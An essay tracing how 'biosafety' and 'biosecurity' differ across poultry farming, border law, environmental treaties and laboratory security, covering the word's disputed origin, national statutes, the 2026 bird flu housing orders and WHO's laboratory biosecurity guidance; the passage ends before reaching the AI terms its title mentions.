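# The competing meanings of "biosecurity" and what they suggest about the terms "AI safety" and "AI security"

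## Biosafety, biosecurity and where the second word came from

Biosecurity is protection against harm from living organisms, and professions differ over which harm and which protection they mean. An inspector could write "the site must improve its biosecurity" about any premises, but a poultry vet who read it would look at people's boots. Cunningham and Fairchild, of the University of Georgia's advisory service for farmers, define biosecurity as procedures that keep disease-causing organisms from entering poultry flocks and spreading in them. In practice, these are small routines. The North Dakota Department of Agriculture, in *Proper biosecurity can prevent the spread of disease*, advises poultry workers to park in one specified area, arrive in clean clothes and dedicated footwear, wash their hands before they start and use the footbaths they pass.

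At Mississippi State University, the purpose of biosecurity is to prevent the loss, theft or misuse of biological material and research information. A laboratory manager with this aim would check the freezer, asking who holds the keys and whether the inventory matches the vials.

A defence official would begin with a possible attacker. *What is Biosecurity*, an explainer from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a US non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, defines the term as policies and practices against "the deliberate misuse of biology to cause harm". NTI's tutorial *Biosecurity* covers tasks ranging from intelligence work on groups interested in biological terrorism to disease surveillance and the development of treatments. The vet, the manager and the official could each do the job well and still leave the site exposed to what worried the other two.

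In a background paper for a meeting on the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans such weapons, the United Nations (2008) also noted that "biosecurity" did not seem to mean exactly the same thing in different fields of health.

### Biosafety in the laboratory and in environmental law

"Biosafety" is the older word and seems easier to define. The World Health Organization, quoted in *Restricting the role of biosecurity* (Zmorzynska and Hunger, 2008), defines it for laboratories as the containment principles, technologies and practices that prevent "unintentional exposure to pathogens and toxins, or their accidental release". *Biosafety*, a page from ASPR, the US government's health preparedness agency, describes these measures as specific practices, safety equipment and specially designed buildings that protect workers, the surrounding community and the environment.

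People who teach the subject often say that biosafety protects people from germs and biosecurity protects germs from people. NTI's tutorial describes biosafety as "Keeping bad bugs from good people" and biosecurity as "Keeping bad people from bad bugs". This distinction fits only laboratories. A poultry farm has no collection of cultures to steal, and a virus may arrive in the droppings of a wild duck. The farm's footbaths protect chickens from germs, so the distinction would class them as biosafety, but farmers and vets call them biosecurity. NTI's tutorial acknowledges, right below the slogan, that the meaning of "biosecurity" differs between human, animal and plant health.

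The slogan is a little too neat even inside the laboratory. *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics* (2024) quotes the US health department's definition of biosecurity, which includes loss alongside theft and intentional release. Under that definition, a technician who mislays a vial causes a biosecurity failure without being a bad person. The US Department of Defense covers both biosafety and biosecurity in a programme called "biological surety". According to *Pathogen Security* (2015), the programme guards dangerous agents from theft and misuse and makes sure that people work with them safely.

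The same NTI tutorial presents "biosafety" as having one consistent meaning across human, animal and plant health, but environmental lawyers would disagree. Governments adopted the *Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety* in 2000 under the Convention on Biological Diversity. Article 1 says the treaty's objective is adequate protection in the "safe transfer, handling and use of living modified organisms" that may harm biological diversity. It also takes risks to human health into account and concentrates on movements across borders. A living modified organism, such as a genetically modified maize seed, has a new combination of genetic material created using modern biotechnology.

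So a shipload of modified maize seed ordered for planting is a biosafety matter under the treaty, although the seed infects nobody and has not escaped from anywhere. A laboratory biosafety officer, trained in the use of cabinets, gloves and air filters, would have little to contribute. Conversely, a technician's needle-stick injury involving an unmodified bacterium is a classic biosafety incident but falls outside the treaty's objective.

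The laboratory and environmental senses of "biosafety" probably have a common origin. Zmorzynska and Hunger trace the concept to the 1970s and recombinant DNA technology, the joining of genetic material from different organisms. Scientists at the time worried about modified microbes escaping from the laboratory. When companies later began releasing modified crops on purpose, the same vocabulary was available. Some official usage still combines the two senses. *Biosecurity Concept* (Renault, Humblet and Saegerman, 2021) reproduces Belgium's definition, which covers both the use of genetically modified organisms and the contained use of organisms that cause human disease. Below, "biosafety" alone refers to the laboratory sense, and "environmental biosafety" refers to the environmental one.

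### Three questions for sorting the senses

Three questions sort these uses better than a slogan with two nouns, which cannot distinguish so many. The first is what the measures protect. The second is whether they guard against natural events, accidents or deliberate acts. The third is whether the barrier keeps organisms out of a place, keeps them in, or keeps people away from them.

An outbreak counts as an "accident" only if it begins with an organism already in somebody's custody. People can also spread natural diseases unintentionally. Lancaster Farming's *Md. poultry growers cautioned on Avian* (1983) reports that investigators suspected children had started an avian influenza outbreak in Pennsylvania by playing near ponds and then tracking waterfowl droppings into a poultry house. That case counts as "nature" because nobody had been keeping or studying the virus.

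Answering these questions for the uses described so far separates three senses. "Agricultural biosecurity" is the poultry vet's sense, widened to include crops and invasive species. "Laboratory biosecurity" is the manager's sense. "Misuse biosecurity" means policies against any deliberate use of biology to cause harm, inside or outside a laboratory, which is how NTI defines "biosecurity".

| Sense | What the measures protect | Source of harm | Direction of the barrier |
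|---|---|---|---|
| Biosafety (laboratory) | Workers, the community, the environment | Accident | Organisms stay in |
| Biosafety (environmental law) | Biological diversity, and human health | Unintended effects of an intended use | Controls on what crosses a border and what growers release |
| Agricultural biosecurity | Flocks, herds, crops, native species | Mostly nature | Organisms stay out; after an outbreak, they also stay in |
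| Laboratory biosecurity | Whoever a stolen organism could harm | Intent, plus loss | People stay away from organisms |
| Misuse biosecurity | Whoever an attacker could harm | Intent | People stay away from organisms and from the means to make them |

The environmental sense fits awkwardly under accidental harm. A farmer who plants modified seed does so on purpose but means no harm, so any damage is accidental only in the loose sense that nobody wanted it.

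The column on protection also shows how the germs-and-people formula can mislead. Laboratory biosecurity secures germs to prevent their misuse, not to protect the germs themselves. *Pathogen Security* makes this explicit by defining biosecurity in terms of materials that somebody could use to harm people, livestock, agriculture or the environment.

Biosafety holds organisms in, but farm biosecurity aims to keep them both in and out, so direction does not cleanly separate the two terms. Renault and colleagues divide biosecurity into bio-exclusion, which prevents the introduction of pathogens, and bio-containment, which reduces their spread. *What is a biosecurity measure?* (2022), by a group of researchers on pig farming, similarly proposes a definition that covers the spread of a pathogen "to, within, or from a farm".

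A poultry industry manual from the Delmarva peninsula, on the US east coast, describes how to keep organisms both out of a farm and in it during a single visit. *Economic Assessment of the 1983-84 Avian Influenza Eradication Program* (Lasley, Short and Henson, 1985) reprints the manual. To keep organisms out, a supervisor who suspects disease on a farm parks well away from the poultry house, puts on clean clothing and disinfects boots and gloves on arrival. To keep them in, the supervisor then runs the car through a car wash and sprays the inside with disinfectant before driving to another farm. A laboratory biosafety officer would recognise this second set of precautions. They differ from biosafety in the source of harm, because nobody was deliberately keeping the virus on the farm.

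### Where "biosecurity" came from

Published accounts of the word's origin differ by more than twenty years and disagree about the field it came from. Merriam-Webster's *biosecurity* entry gives 1973 as the first known use. NTI's explainer dates one of the first definitions to agriculture in the 1980s and all uses of the term to the past four decades. Renault and colleagues say the word originally belonged to the control of biological weapons and reached animal health in the 1980s. Zmorzynska and Hunger write that the term "was unheard of before 1995" and appeared alongside discussion of bioterrorism. Enemark gives no year in *Beyond biosafety* but similarly describes biosecurity as relatively new and arising mainly from concern about the deliberate misuse of microbes, whereas laboratories have practised biosafety for decades.

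Renault and colleagues found that the word first appeared in PubMed, the main index of medical research, in 1987. That is eight years earlier than Zmorzynska and Hunger's account allows, and PubMed is a poor place to look for farm vocabulary. An older example is in the economic assessment by Lasley and colleagues, which the US Department of Agriculture issued in January 1985. The federal government had spent over $60 million on eradicating the outbreak, and consumers paid about $349 million more for food over six months. The economists wrote that the poultry industry might "continue to enforce greater biosecurity measures" to make the spread of disease less likely. They added that some producers were considering larger units, so that a feed truck could deliver a full load to one place and be disinfected before going to the next farm.

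Lasley and colleagues do not define "biosecurity" or put it in quotation marks, and "continue" implies that the industry was already practicing it. As economists writing about egg prices, they are unlikely to have coined the word. They presumably picked it up from people who worked with poultry and were using it during or before the outbreak.

It is harder to say how much earlier the word was in use. The *Lancaster Farming* article appeared sixteen months earlier, in September 1983, and gave the advice of Edward Mallinson, a poultry veterinarian at the University of Maryland. Mallinson wanted producers to keep out anyone who had been on farms in the infected county unless the visitor wore protective headwear, disinfected boots and freshly laundered coveralls. He also wanted egg trays to be new or disinfected. The North Dakota guidance lists much the same precautions under biosecurity, while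 the 1983 article uses the term "sanitation security programs". One article is little evidence of the terms used across the trade, but it suggests that the practice was well established while its name was still unsettled.

People in farming were using the word "biosecurity" in the 1980s, and New Zealand passed a Biosecurity Act in 1993. The claim that nobody had heard of the word before 1995 is wrong by at least ten years.

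The weapons-first account has less support than its frequent repetition suggests. Renault and colleagues cite no early text for it. Their example of the "first definition" comes from a Belgian government website they consulted in December 2021, and describes preventing loss, theft and intentional release. This is good evidence of what the word means in Belgian laboratories now, but it cannot show what anyone meant by it before 1985.

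NTI's history suggests how the mistake might arise. Governments worried about biological weapons long before poultry farmers called measures such as footbaths "biosecurity". The Biological Weapons Convention came into force in 1975, and defence ministries in the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union ran defensive research on particular pathogens. NTI notes that for most of the twentieth century nobody grouped such activities under the label "biosecurity". But three sentences later the explainer says that biosecurity in this period "fell largely within the realm of defense ministries", which applies the later word to the earlier work. A reader who misses the shift will conclude that the ministries used the word themselves.

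Merriam-Webster dates the word to 1973 but supplies no quotation, so we can't tell whether the writer was discussing poultry, microbes or weapons. The dictionary's definition, security from exposure to harmful biological agents, would suit any of them. Such dates usually rest on a real text in an editor's file, so it would be rash to dismiss this one. If the text concerns weapons, Renault and colleagues were right after all. For now, the best-supported account is that American poultry producers were using the word by the mid-1980s and that its inventor is unknown.

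Enemark's account holds up better as a history of laboratory biosecurity alone. NTI dates the first, cursory American oversight of institutions outside government to the mid-1990s, and the World Health Organization's definition of laboratory biosecurity to 2006. The growth of the literature is also consistent with the term catching on late. Renault and colleagues count an average of five PubMed papers a year with the word in the 1990s, 127 from 2000 to 2010 and 680 from 2011 to 2020. Zmorzynska and Hunger attribute the sharp rise in use to the 2001 anthrax letters. The PubMed counts cannot confirm that, because they include papers on hen houses as well as high-security laboratories.

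The dispute over the word's origin matters because an argument about present usage relies on it. Zmorzynska and Hunger want to confine biosecurity to what they call "its original aim of preventing deliberate outbreaks of disease". But the 1985 assessment documents an earlier aim, which was to stop bird flu from travelling between farms on a feed truck. Zmorzynska and Hunger's other reasons for a narrow definition, such as the fear that a security label will make health research more secretive, do not depend on who used the word first.

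## Agricultural and border biosecurity: keeping pests and diseases out

The interpretation section of New Zealand's *Biosecurity Act 1993* defines "biosecurity clearance", "biosecurity control area" and "biosecurity database", but not "biosecurity" itself. Readers have to work out its meaning from the Act's long title, which concerns the "exclusion, eradication, and effective management of pests and unwanted organisms".

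An organism is "unwanted" if an official called a chief technical officer believes it is "capable or potentially capable of causing unwanted harm" to natural and physical resources or to human health. Those resources include soil, water, landscapes and buildings, so a termite that eats houses could qualify, as could a cattle virus. Most decisions about genetically modified organisms fall under a separate 1996 law on new organisms. An organism that the authorities have approved for import under that law is not normally "unwanted", but it can become so if it escapes from a containment facility. The Biosecurity Act then applies, although a laboratory would call the escape a biosafety failure.

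The Australian Government's *Biosecurity Act 2015* does not define "biosecurity" either. Its central term is "biosecurity risk", which for most of the Act means the likelihood that a disease or pest will enter Australia, establish itself or spread, and its potential to harm people, animals, plants or the environment, or to cause economic losses. The Act also treats people as possible carriers. An officer can impose a "human biosecurity control order" on someone who may have a listed disease, and the order can include isolation, vaccination or treatment. New Zealand's Act protects human health too, but its definition of "organism" excludes human beings.

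The United Nations' Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) used a still broader definition. Its *Biosecurity in Food and Agriculture* (2003), a paper for the organisation's agriculture committee, describes biosecurity as "managing biological risks associated with food and agriculture in a holistic manner". The term covers food safety, plant pests, animal diseases (including those that pass to people), invasive species and the release of modified organisms. A footnote reserves "biosafety" for modified organisms, which the main text includes under biosecurity. In FAO's usage, the shipload of modified maize seed that counts as a biosafety matter under the Cartagena Protocol is therefore also a biosecurity matter. FAO found no suitable equivalent for the English word in Chinese, French or Spanish, so it kept "biosecurity" in those versions. The statement of scope does not mention deliberate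 attack, so it is narrower than the single definitions that others have proposed for every biological threat.

FAO followed the paper with a toolkit in 2007. *The Biosecurity Approach* (Quinlan, Alden and colleagues, 2016) reviewed FAO's usage for the International Plant Protection Convention, a treaty on plant pests. It describes the toolkit as a guide to building national systems, which can range from separate agencies for food, animals and plants to one integrated service. A companion publication on legislation gives the objective as responding to all pests and diseases that seriously threaten farming, forestry, fisheries, native wildlife or human health. eFeedLink's *FAO experts convene to enhance integrated biosecurity index* (2024) reports that FAO has built on the toolkit to measure countries' progress in five sectors: land animals, aquatic animals, plants, food safety, and forestry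 with invasive species. Modified organisms no longer have their own heading.

Quinlan and colleagues call the approach vague, though increasingly important, and note that the plant treaty's glossary has no entry for "biosecurity". They also found FAO publications that use the word for measures on a single farm, and they think this has led different professions to use the word differently.

Of the three laws, only the European Union's *Animal Health Law* (2016), formally Regulation 2016/429, defines "biosecurity" itself. It means "the sum of management and physical measures designed to reduce the risk" that diseases will arrive, develop or spread "to, from and within" an animal population or a place. "Disease" means infection or infestation in animals, so the definition doesn't cover a wheat fungus, or an invasive squirrel unless the concern is a disease it might carry.

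| Text | Human disease | Food safety | Modified organisms | Invasive species |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Zealand Act, 1993 | As a harm that organisms cause | Not in the definitions | Mostly under a separate law | Yes |
| Australian Act, 2015 | Yes, including orders for patients | Not in the definition | Not in the definition | Yes |
| FAO paper, 2003 | Diseases from animals and food | Yes | Yes | Yes |
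| EU Animal Health Law, 2016 | Only if the pathogen also affects animals | No | No | No |

### At the border

Border biosecurity starts overseas. New Zealand's Ministry for Primary Industries' *Purpose of the biosecurity system* lists four stages: "pre-border risk management and standard setting", border management, readiness and response, and long-term pest management.

Suppose a company wants to send hatching eggs to Australia from a country with highly pathogenic avian influenza, the severe form of bird flu. Officials would begin with an import risk analysis, which estimates how likely the virus is to arrive in the eggs and infect Australian birds, and how much damage would follow. FAO's *Technical Consultation on Biological Risk Management in Food and Agriculture* (2003), the report of a meeting in Bangkok, distinguishes two ways to analyse risk. The "toxicology model" multiplies a hazard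 by the exposure to it. The "adverse event" model uses the probability of an event and the magnitude of its consequences. The adverse event model suits a virus better because one infected egg could start an outbreak of any size. Australia also bases its definition of biosecurity risk on this model.

Officials then compare the estimate with the risk that the country is willing to accept. Section 5 of the Australian Act commits the country to a high level of protection, which means reducing risks "to a very low level, but not to zero". A target of zero would rule out a great deal of trade, and governments have accepted limits on their restrictions. FAO's regional representative told the Bangkok meeting that governments may protect life and health, but without creating unjustified barriers to trade. That principle comes from a World Trade Organization agreement. Laboratory security has no equivalent,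 because no treaty gives people a right to be fairly considered for access to dangerous pathogens.

If the analysis finds that the eggs pose too great a risk, the government can prohibit them. Otherwise it can admit them on conditions, such as a permit. The Bangkok report says that large importers often found it cheaper to help exporters meet the standard at the source than to rely on catching problems at the port.

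Inspection is the next stage. According to the Australian Department of Agriculture's *Biosecurity legislation*, goods come under biosecurity control as soon as they enter Australian airspace or coastal waters, which generally extend 12 nautical miles out. The aircraft has to land at an approved first point of entry, where officers can inspect the eggs, take samples, question people and demand documents. They release the consignment if they are satisfied, but can order treatment, re-export or destruction if they find the risk unacceptable.

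Quarantine allows time to detect infections that are invisible on arrival. The Animal Health Law describes it as isolating animals from any direct or indirect contact with others outside their group for a specified period, during which they are observed and, if appropriate, tested and treated. By the end of that period, an infected bird that looked healthy on arrival should have fallen ill or tested positive.

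Surveillance is meant to detect pests and diseases that get past border controls. In Australia, the Director of Biosecurity can set up monitoring zones. New Zealand also relies on the public. Anyone who comes across an organism that they should realise is not normally seen in the country must tell the ministry or risk a fine of up to NZ$5,000.

When surveillance finds a pest, the authorities try to eradicate it. If they fail, "biosecurity" then covers managing the pest over the long term. Environment Guide's *Biosecurity Act 1993*, a summary of the New Zealand law, includes both eradication and the control of established pests. Regional plans there can contain a "good neighbour rule", which requires landholders to manage a pest that would spread and impose costs on their neighbours.

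### On the farm

Wild birds bypass all of these stages. New Zealand's Act defines a "pathway" as a movement of goods or craft that could spread harmful organisms, which excludes bird migration. Australia's definition of risk does include diseases that wild birds bring in, but officers cannot direct a bird to a first point of entry. The wall of the poultry shed is often the most important barrier against avian influenza.

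The Animal Health Law lists measures a farmer can take against disease. Fences, roofs and netting separate the farm's animals from wild ones. Entry procedures apply to people, vehicles, products and new animals, because any of them can carry in a pathogen. The farmer isolates new and sick animals from the rest, cleans and disinfects boots, tools and floors, and controls rodents and insects, which entry procedures don't stop. The farmer also needs a safe way to dispose of carcasses.

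A draft chapter on the US Department of Agriculture's website (USDA, 2024) uses "internal biosecurity" for measures that slow the spread of pathogens within a population. A farmer practises it by keeping separate boots for each shed, in case one is already infected.

All this became compulsory in England in November 2026. Defra's *National Housing Order declared to protect birds from Avian Influenza* (2026), an announcement from the British environment and farming ministry, describes a prevention zone and a housing order. The prevention zone took effect across the whole country on 11 November and applies to every keeper, including someone with a few pet hens. The housing order began two days later and applies to anyone with 50 or more birds, and to smaller keepers who sell or give away eggs, poultry products or live birds. A household that keeps a dozen hens and eats all the eggs may leave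 the birds outdoors in a fenced run, but the prevention zone still requires it to disinfect boots.

Defra's rules follow the same pattern as the European list, with details aimed at wild birds. Keepers must put feed and water out of wild birds' reach and fence poultry off from ponds. The enhanced measures also require them to keep records and report changes in egg production. A drop in laying can be an early sign of infection, so these reports are also part of the national surveillance system.

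The rest of the region acted within days. FarmingUK's *Northern Ireland imposes bird flu housing order after Co Tyrone outbreak* (2026) reports that keepers in Northern Ireland had to house their birds, or otherwise separate them from wild ones, from 19 November. *Wales orders poultry housing as bird flu threat rises* (Dunn, 2026) reports that the Welsh order began at noon on 23 November, and Ireland issued one too. Defra's announcement refers to an "escalating number" of confirmed cases without giving a total. Defra puts the risk to human health at "very low" and expects no overall effect on the supply of Christmas turkeys, in a country that produces about eight million turkeys a year.

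Even in this setting, the meaning of "biosecurity" varies slightly. Britain's chief vet, Christine Middlemiss, urged keepers to comply with the housing measures "and to exercise robust biosecurity", as though the two were separate. Under the European definition, which covers roofs and netting, keeping the birds indoors counts as biosecurity.

### Security without an enemy

In agriculture, the harm that biosecurity guards against usually comes from nature, commerce or carelessness, such as a farmhand forgetting the footbath. The November outbreaks were not deliberate attacks. The Irish Times' *Compulsory housing order issued for poultry and captive birds* (2026) attributes the growing risk to poor weather and falling temperatures. It also reports the Irish government's view that biosecurity is the single most effective way to keep the virus from passing from wild birds to poultry or between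 flocks. For pests in general, FAO blames the growth of trade and travel.

In agricultural biosecurity, "security" means protection against a loss, whatever the cause. This is a normal use of the word. Food security, for example, means dependable access to food, which a drought can threaten as well as a siege can. The word causes confusion only when readers associate security with guards and intelligence reports.

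Smugglers are the closest thing to an adversary in ordinary border work, and the New Zealand Act treats them more harshly than forgetful tourists. A traveller who wrongly declares that a bag contains no restricted goods faces a fine of up to NZ$1,000. Someone who knowingly possesses unauthorised goods, such as imports that have bypassed clearance, faces up to five years in prison, a fine of up to NZ$100,000, or both. But the prosecution has to show only that this person knew the goods were unauthorised, not that they intended to spread a pest or disease. Someone who smuggles sausages presumably wants to eat or sell them, and would regret starting an epidemic.

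### Foot-and-mouth disease, released on purpose

A deliberate attack is harder to classify. Foot-and-mouth disease is a highly contagious viral infection of cattle, pigs, sheep and other cloven-hoofed animals. An attacker might carry infected material into a country and leave it in a feed trough. This resembles agricultural biosecurity because the attack threatens herds and the barrier is supposed to keep an organism out, but it also resembles misuse biosecurity because the harm is intentional.

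For most purposes, the statutes treat deliberate and accidental introductions the same way. New Zealand classes the foot-and-mouth virus as an "unwanted organism" because of what it can do to livestock, however it got there. Australia's definition of biosecurity risk does not include motive. Its rules on ballast water, which ships carry for stability and which can spread marine pests, cover taking up and discharging the water "whether deliberately, accidentally or as part of a ballast water exchange". In the EU, an "outbreak" is an officially confirmed occurrence of a listed or emerging disease in one or more animals. Once a vet confirms foot-and-mouth disease, the authorities can draw a protection zone around the farm and a surveillance zone around that, whether or not someone introduced the virus deliberately.

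Intent does matter for punishment. Section 52 of the New Zealand Act forbids people to knowingly spread a pest or unwanted organism, and the maximum sentence is again five years. Many lesser offences are ones of strict liability, which means the prosecution does not have to prove intent. The Act also treats sabotage like an accident when it causes the victim to break the rules. A person facing a civil penalty can avoid it by showing that the failure was due to an event beyond their control, such as "natural disaster, mechanical failure, or sabotage", that they could not have foreseen or prevented the event, and that they took reasonable steps afterwards.

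Under the Animal Health Law, hostile intent matters earlier, when officials choose which diseases to regulate. A disease can qualify for the EU's list partly because its agent "could be used for the purpose of bioterrorism". That is one of several alternative grounds, and the disease must first meet other conditions, including that it is transmissible and that effective countermeasures exist. Legislators named foot-and-mouth disease and highly pathogenic avian influenza in the law itself, so neither needs the bioterrorism ground.

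So the laws can handle a deliberate outbreak once it has begun. Agricultural biosecurity is less able to prevent one, because its methods assume that people are careless or greedy at worst. An attacker would simply ignore a disinfectant footbath. Import risk analysis estimates how often a pathogen is likely to arrive by each route, but past trade is a poor guide to what an attacker will do, since they can look for the route with the weakest checks. Tracing has a similar weakness, because vets follow the animals, vehicles and people that have left an infected farm, which would not lead them to a second farm that the attacker had visited separately.

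The attacker must also get the virus, possibly from a laboratory. Article 16 of the Animal Health Law requires laboratories that handle disease agents to take "appropriate biosecurity, biosafety and bio-containment measures". The stated purpose is to keep the agents from escaping and reaching animals outside, which most laboratory staff would call biosafety, and the article does not mention theft.

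## Laboratory biosecurity: keeping dangerous microbes from theft and misuse

Theft, which Article 16 leaves out, is central to the laboratory sense of "biosecurity". The World Health Organization (WHO) issued its first guidance devoted to the subject, *Biorisk management*, in 2006. It defines laboratory biosecurity as "protection, control and accountability for valuable biological materials" in laboratories. Accountability means that a named person answers for each item. WHO noted that vets, ecologists and arms control specialists already used "biosecurity" in their own ways, so it worked with FAO and the World Organisation for Animal Health on a definition confined to laboratories.

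Two years later, 97 members of the Biological Weapons Convention attended a meeting that agreed a common understanding of "biosafety" and "biosecurity" in the context of the treaty, according to UN Geneva's press release *Refinement, Structure and Focus* (2008). UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, says they adopted the meeting's report by consensus. *Biosafety professionals as stakeholders in the BTWC* (Burns, Byers and colleagues, 2019) gives the wording used in that context. WHO's *Laboratory biosecurity guidance* (2024) replaced the 2006 text with a longer definition.

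| Definition | What it protects | What it guards against |
|---|---|---|
| WHO, 2006 | Valuable biological materials in laboratories | Unauthorised access, loss, theft, misuse, diversion, intentional release |
| Convention, as Burns and colleagues give it | Biological agents, toxins and related resources | The same, plus unauthorised retention and transfer |
| WHO, 2024 | Biological material, technology and information, with the equipment, methods, skills and data for handling them | The same as in 2006, plus accidental release and "even weaponization" |

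WHO used "valuable" broadly in 2006. Owners and regulators could consider a material's economic or historical worth as well as its danger, and WHO's examples included baking and brewing yeasts and samples from other planets. Stealing a brewery's yeast would therefore be a biosecurity breach even though it would endanger nobody, which makes this definition an exception to the rule that laboratory biosecurity secures germs only because of the harm they could do. In practice, WHO expected most cultures to need no special protection and advised laboratories to destroy those they no longer needed.

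The Convention wording concentrates on agents and toxins, and its addition of "retention" fills a gap by covering people who keep material they already have. The Arms Control Association's 2003 article *Preventing the Misuse of Pathogens* reports that after South Africa dismantled its apartheid-era biological weapons programme in 1993, former programme scientists secretly kept virulent strains, hoping to develop commercial vaccines, and tried to sell cultures abroad.

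### What WHO changed in 2024

In 2006, WHO told laboratories to protect information, but mostly the kind that would help a thief find the material, such as inventories and storage locations. The 2024 definition treats information as worth stealing in itself. Scientists built a poliovirus from scratch in 2002, and Koblentz's *Biosecurity Reconsidered* (2010) argues that the growing ability to do this threatens to undermine security measures that only restrict access to stocks. Someone who copies a virus's genetic sequence from a laboratory computer may be able to make the virus without stealing a sample.

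The other large change is the addition of the word "accidental". WHO now says biosecurity aims to prevent "intentional or accidental" unauthorised access, loss and release, although the same glossary still counts inadvertent release as a matter of biosafety. A leaking flask could therefore be a failure of both biosecurity and biosafety. The chapter on risk assessment calls the accidental release of relevant material a biosecurity risk, but two sentences later it says that laboratory biosecurity addresses risks "outside of accidental exposure or release".

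WHO may not mind the overlap between biosafety and laboratory biosecurity, since it now calls them inseparable and puts both under "biological risk management". In many institutions the same officer is responsible for both, so a blurred boundary causes few problems. It causes more where separate departments with separate budgets handle them, because each department can say that a leak is the other's responsibility.

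The 2006 guidance already addressed national regulators as well as laboratories, but the 2024 text proposes a specific division of work between them. Governments would keep a list of regulated materials, and each institution's biosafety committee would review research, including manuscripts before publication. Reviewing manuscripts goes well beyond securing stored microbes and brings the laboratory sense of biosecurity close to misuse biosecurity.

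### Barriers, access and inventory

The security programme at an institute that stores anthrax bacteria begins with physical barriers, such as a perimeter fence, sealed windows and a locked freezer, and may add guards and motion detectors. The barriers should become stricter closer to the bacteria. In November 2002 a man entered a research centre in Almaty, Kazakhstan, apparently to steal dangerous pathogens. The Arms Control Association reports that the authorities arrested him before he got through the second layer of security, which the centre had recently upgraded with American help.

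Access control determines who may pass the barriers. A card or fingerprint reader can admit cleared staff to the freezer room and record each entry. Students, auditors and ventilation engineers may also need to go in, so the institute has to check their reasons, escort them and note when they leave.

The inventory records what the institute holds, where it is and who is responsible for it. WHO suggests having two employees remove material together and wants laboratories to report discrepancies to the authorities as possible theft or loss. The inventory is sensitive because a thief could use it to locate material.

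Inventories work much better for nuclear material than for microbes. Plutonium does not multiply, so if a thief takes enough for a bomb, the site can detect the loss by measuring its stock. Plutonium also emits radiation that instruments can detect at a distance. A thief could take a trace of a culture from a laboratory, leave the vial in place and grow more elsewhere, and the next audit would show no vials missing. WHO notes that microbes can multiply a million-fold in a matter of hours.

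The auditors also could not insist on an exact count of bacteria, because the number changes during ordinary experiments. WHO instead advises laboratories to track containers, such as frozen vials, as separate items. This can reveal a missing vial and show who handled it, but it cannot prove that nobody took a sample.

According to the Arms Control Association, the US Department of Agriculture's inspector-general reported in May 2002 that many of the department's 124 research laboratories were vulnerable to theft and kept inaccurate records of their animal and plant pathogens.

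Laboratory security also cannot remove dangerous microbes from nature, where almost all of them occur. The Arms Control Association argues that it is still worthwhile, because natural strains vary widely in how severe a disease they cause, while laboratories hold strains with known properties. Locking up the laboratory strains forces a would-be attacker to rely on a less dependable source.

### From locks to staff

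In autumn 2001 someone sent letters containing anthrax spores through the American post. The letters killed five people, disrupted the postal service and temporarily shut down the Senate. Koblentz reports that the FBI concluded the sender was a scientist at the US Army's leading biodefence laboratory, though no court tested that conclusion. Valleron (2024), in *Biosécurité et surveillance épidémiologique*, describes the "very probable" sender as a biologist who killed himself.

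If the FBI was right that a cleared scientist sent the anthrax letters, locks would have offered little protection, because such a scientist has a key card, has legitimate reasons to open the freezer and knows the inventory system. WHO had already conceded in 2006 that laboratory biosecurity might not have prevented the letters, but it thought better records of research and access could at least have helped to clear innocent laboratories and people.

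Koblentz writes that the FBI's conclusion led to greater attention to the reliability of staff, and cites a 2009 report on the subject by an American government advisory board. But the Arms Control Association article had already warned in 2003 that "guns, gates, and guards" could not stop a trusted insider from taking a small sample, and suggested motives such as resentment over a missed promotion, money trouble and blackmail. The anthrax case was probably an example of insider theft. The *Handbook of applied biosecurity* from SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, calls the individual employee "both the most important asset and potential liability".

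Under the 2024 guidance, an institute would check a candidate's credentials, references, criminal record and finances before hiring, and might add medical and psychological tests. Supervisors would keep watching staff afterwards, because debt or addiction can begin years into a job. Colleagues could report worrying behaviour anonymously, but WHO insists that the accused be able to reply, since a malicious colleague could abuse the system.

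Personnel checks are more intrusive than locks, and their criteria can be vague. WHO lists "unwanted beliefs" among the things to screen candidates for, but doesn't say which beliefs are unwanted or by whom. It recognises that candidates from abroad could be at a disadvantage because their security records may be hard to obtain, and tells institutions to plan for this.

### Transport and incident response

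Microbes need protection in transit as well as in storage. University researchers have long shared cultures informally through the mail, according to the Arms Control Association. A secure shipment needs advance approval and a chain of custody, a signed record of everyone who holds the package. Numbered security tape shows whether anyone has opened the package. The recipient knows when to expect it and can raise the alarm if it doesn't arrive.

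Incident response covers small warnings as well as thefts. WHO wants staff to report near misses, such as a lost security pass, a stranger loitering outside or a colleague who takes an unusual interest in where the microbes are. The institute also needs to agree in advance with the police and fire service on who may enter and who takes charge.

In rare cases, such as when armed attackers or a flood threaten the building, the safest response is to destroy the collection. Staff need to know which materials to destroy first and how to do it without electricity. Destroying the collection would also serve biosafety, although scientists who spent years assembling it may object.

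### Where safety and security disagree

Much of the equipment serves both biosafety and biosecurity. Self-closing doors and break-resistant windows help to contain microbes and keep out thieves, and a standby generator can power both the ventilation and the alarms. The two goals are more likely to conflict over information than over equipment.

Valleron gives the example of transporting smallpox samples. For safety, the vials need labels so that anyone who handles one knows what is in it, but for security they are better left unlabeled, because a label helps a thief pick out the right vial. Both concerns are unusually serious for smallpox. The disease has been eradicated, so an accidental release could bring it back, and only two laboratories officially hold the virus, so a thief would have few other places to look.

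WHO reached a compromise on a similar problem with laboratory doors. Warning signs used to name the organisms inside, but WHO now recommends that they give only the biosafety level, the responsible investigator's name and emergency contact details. For parcels, the 2024 guidance recommends the required standard labels and the contact details of an expert who can advise rescuers. The contents should stay hidden even if a carrier opens the outer packaging to add dry ice. As long as someone answers the phone, firefighters can find out what the danger is without the sign or label revealing it to a passing thief.

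Toxins show that safety and security can also call for different levels of protection. A toxin, which is a poison made by a living organism, cannot reproduce or spread from one victim to the next, so a spill may poison a technician but will not start an epidemic. Laboratories choose among four biosafety levels according to how lethal and contagious an agent is and whether a vaccine or treatment exists. The Arms Control Association notes that some agents with lower containment needs, such as toxins, might still pose a significant terrorist threat. A laboratory that based its security on biosafety levels would protect these agents too weakly.

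An inventory works fairly well for a purified toxin, though, because the institute can weigh it, much as a nuclear site measures plutonium. The institute also has to guard the bacterium that produces the toxin, since the bacterium still multiplies.

The two aims can require different treatment of waste. For biosafety, killing a culture in a steam steriliser is usually enough. WHO says that security may require further destruction, because somebody could recover DNA or other useful material from what remains. The aims can also conflict over accident reports. Laboratories become safer when they learn from one another's mistakes, but security may require them to keep some details secret.

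### "Strengthen biosecurity" at a veterinary research station

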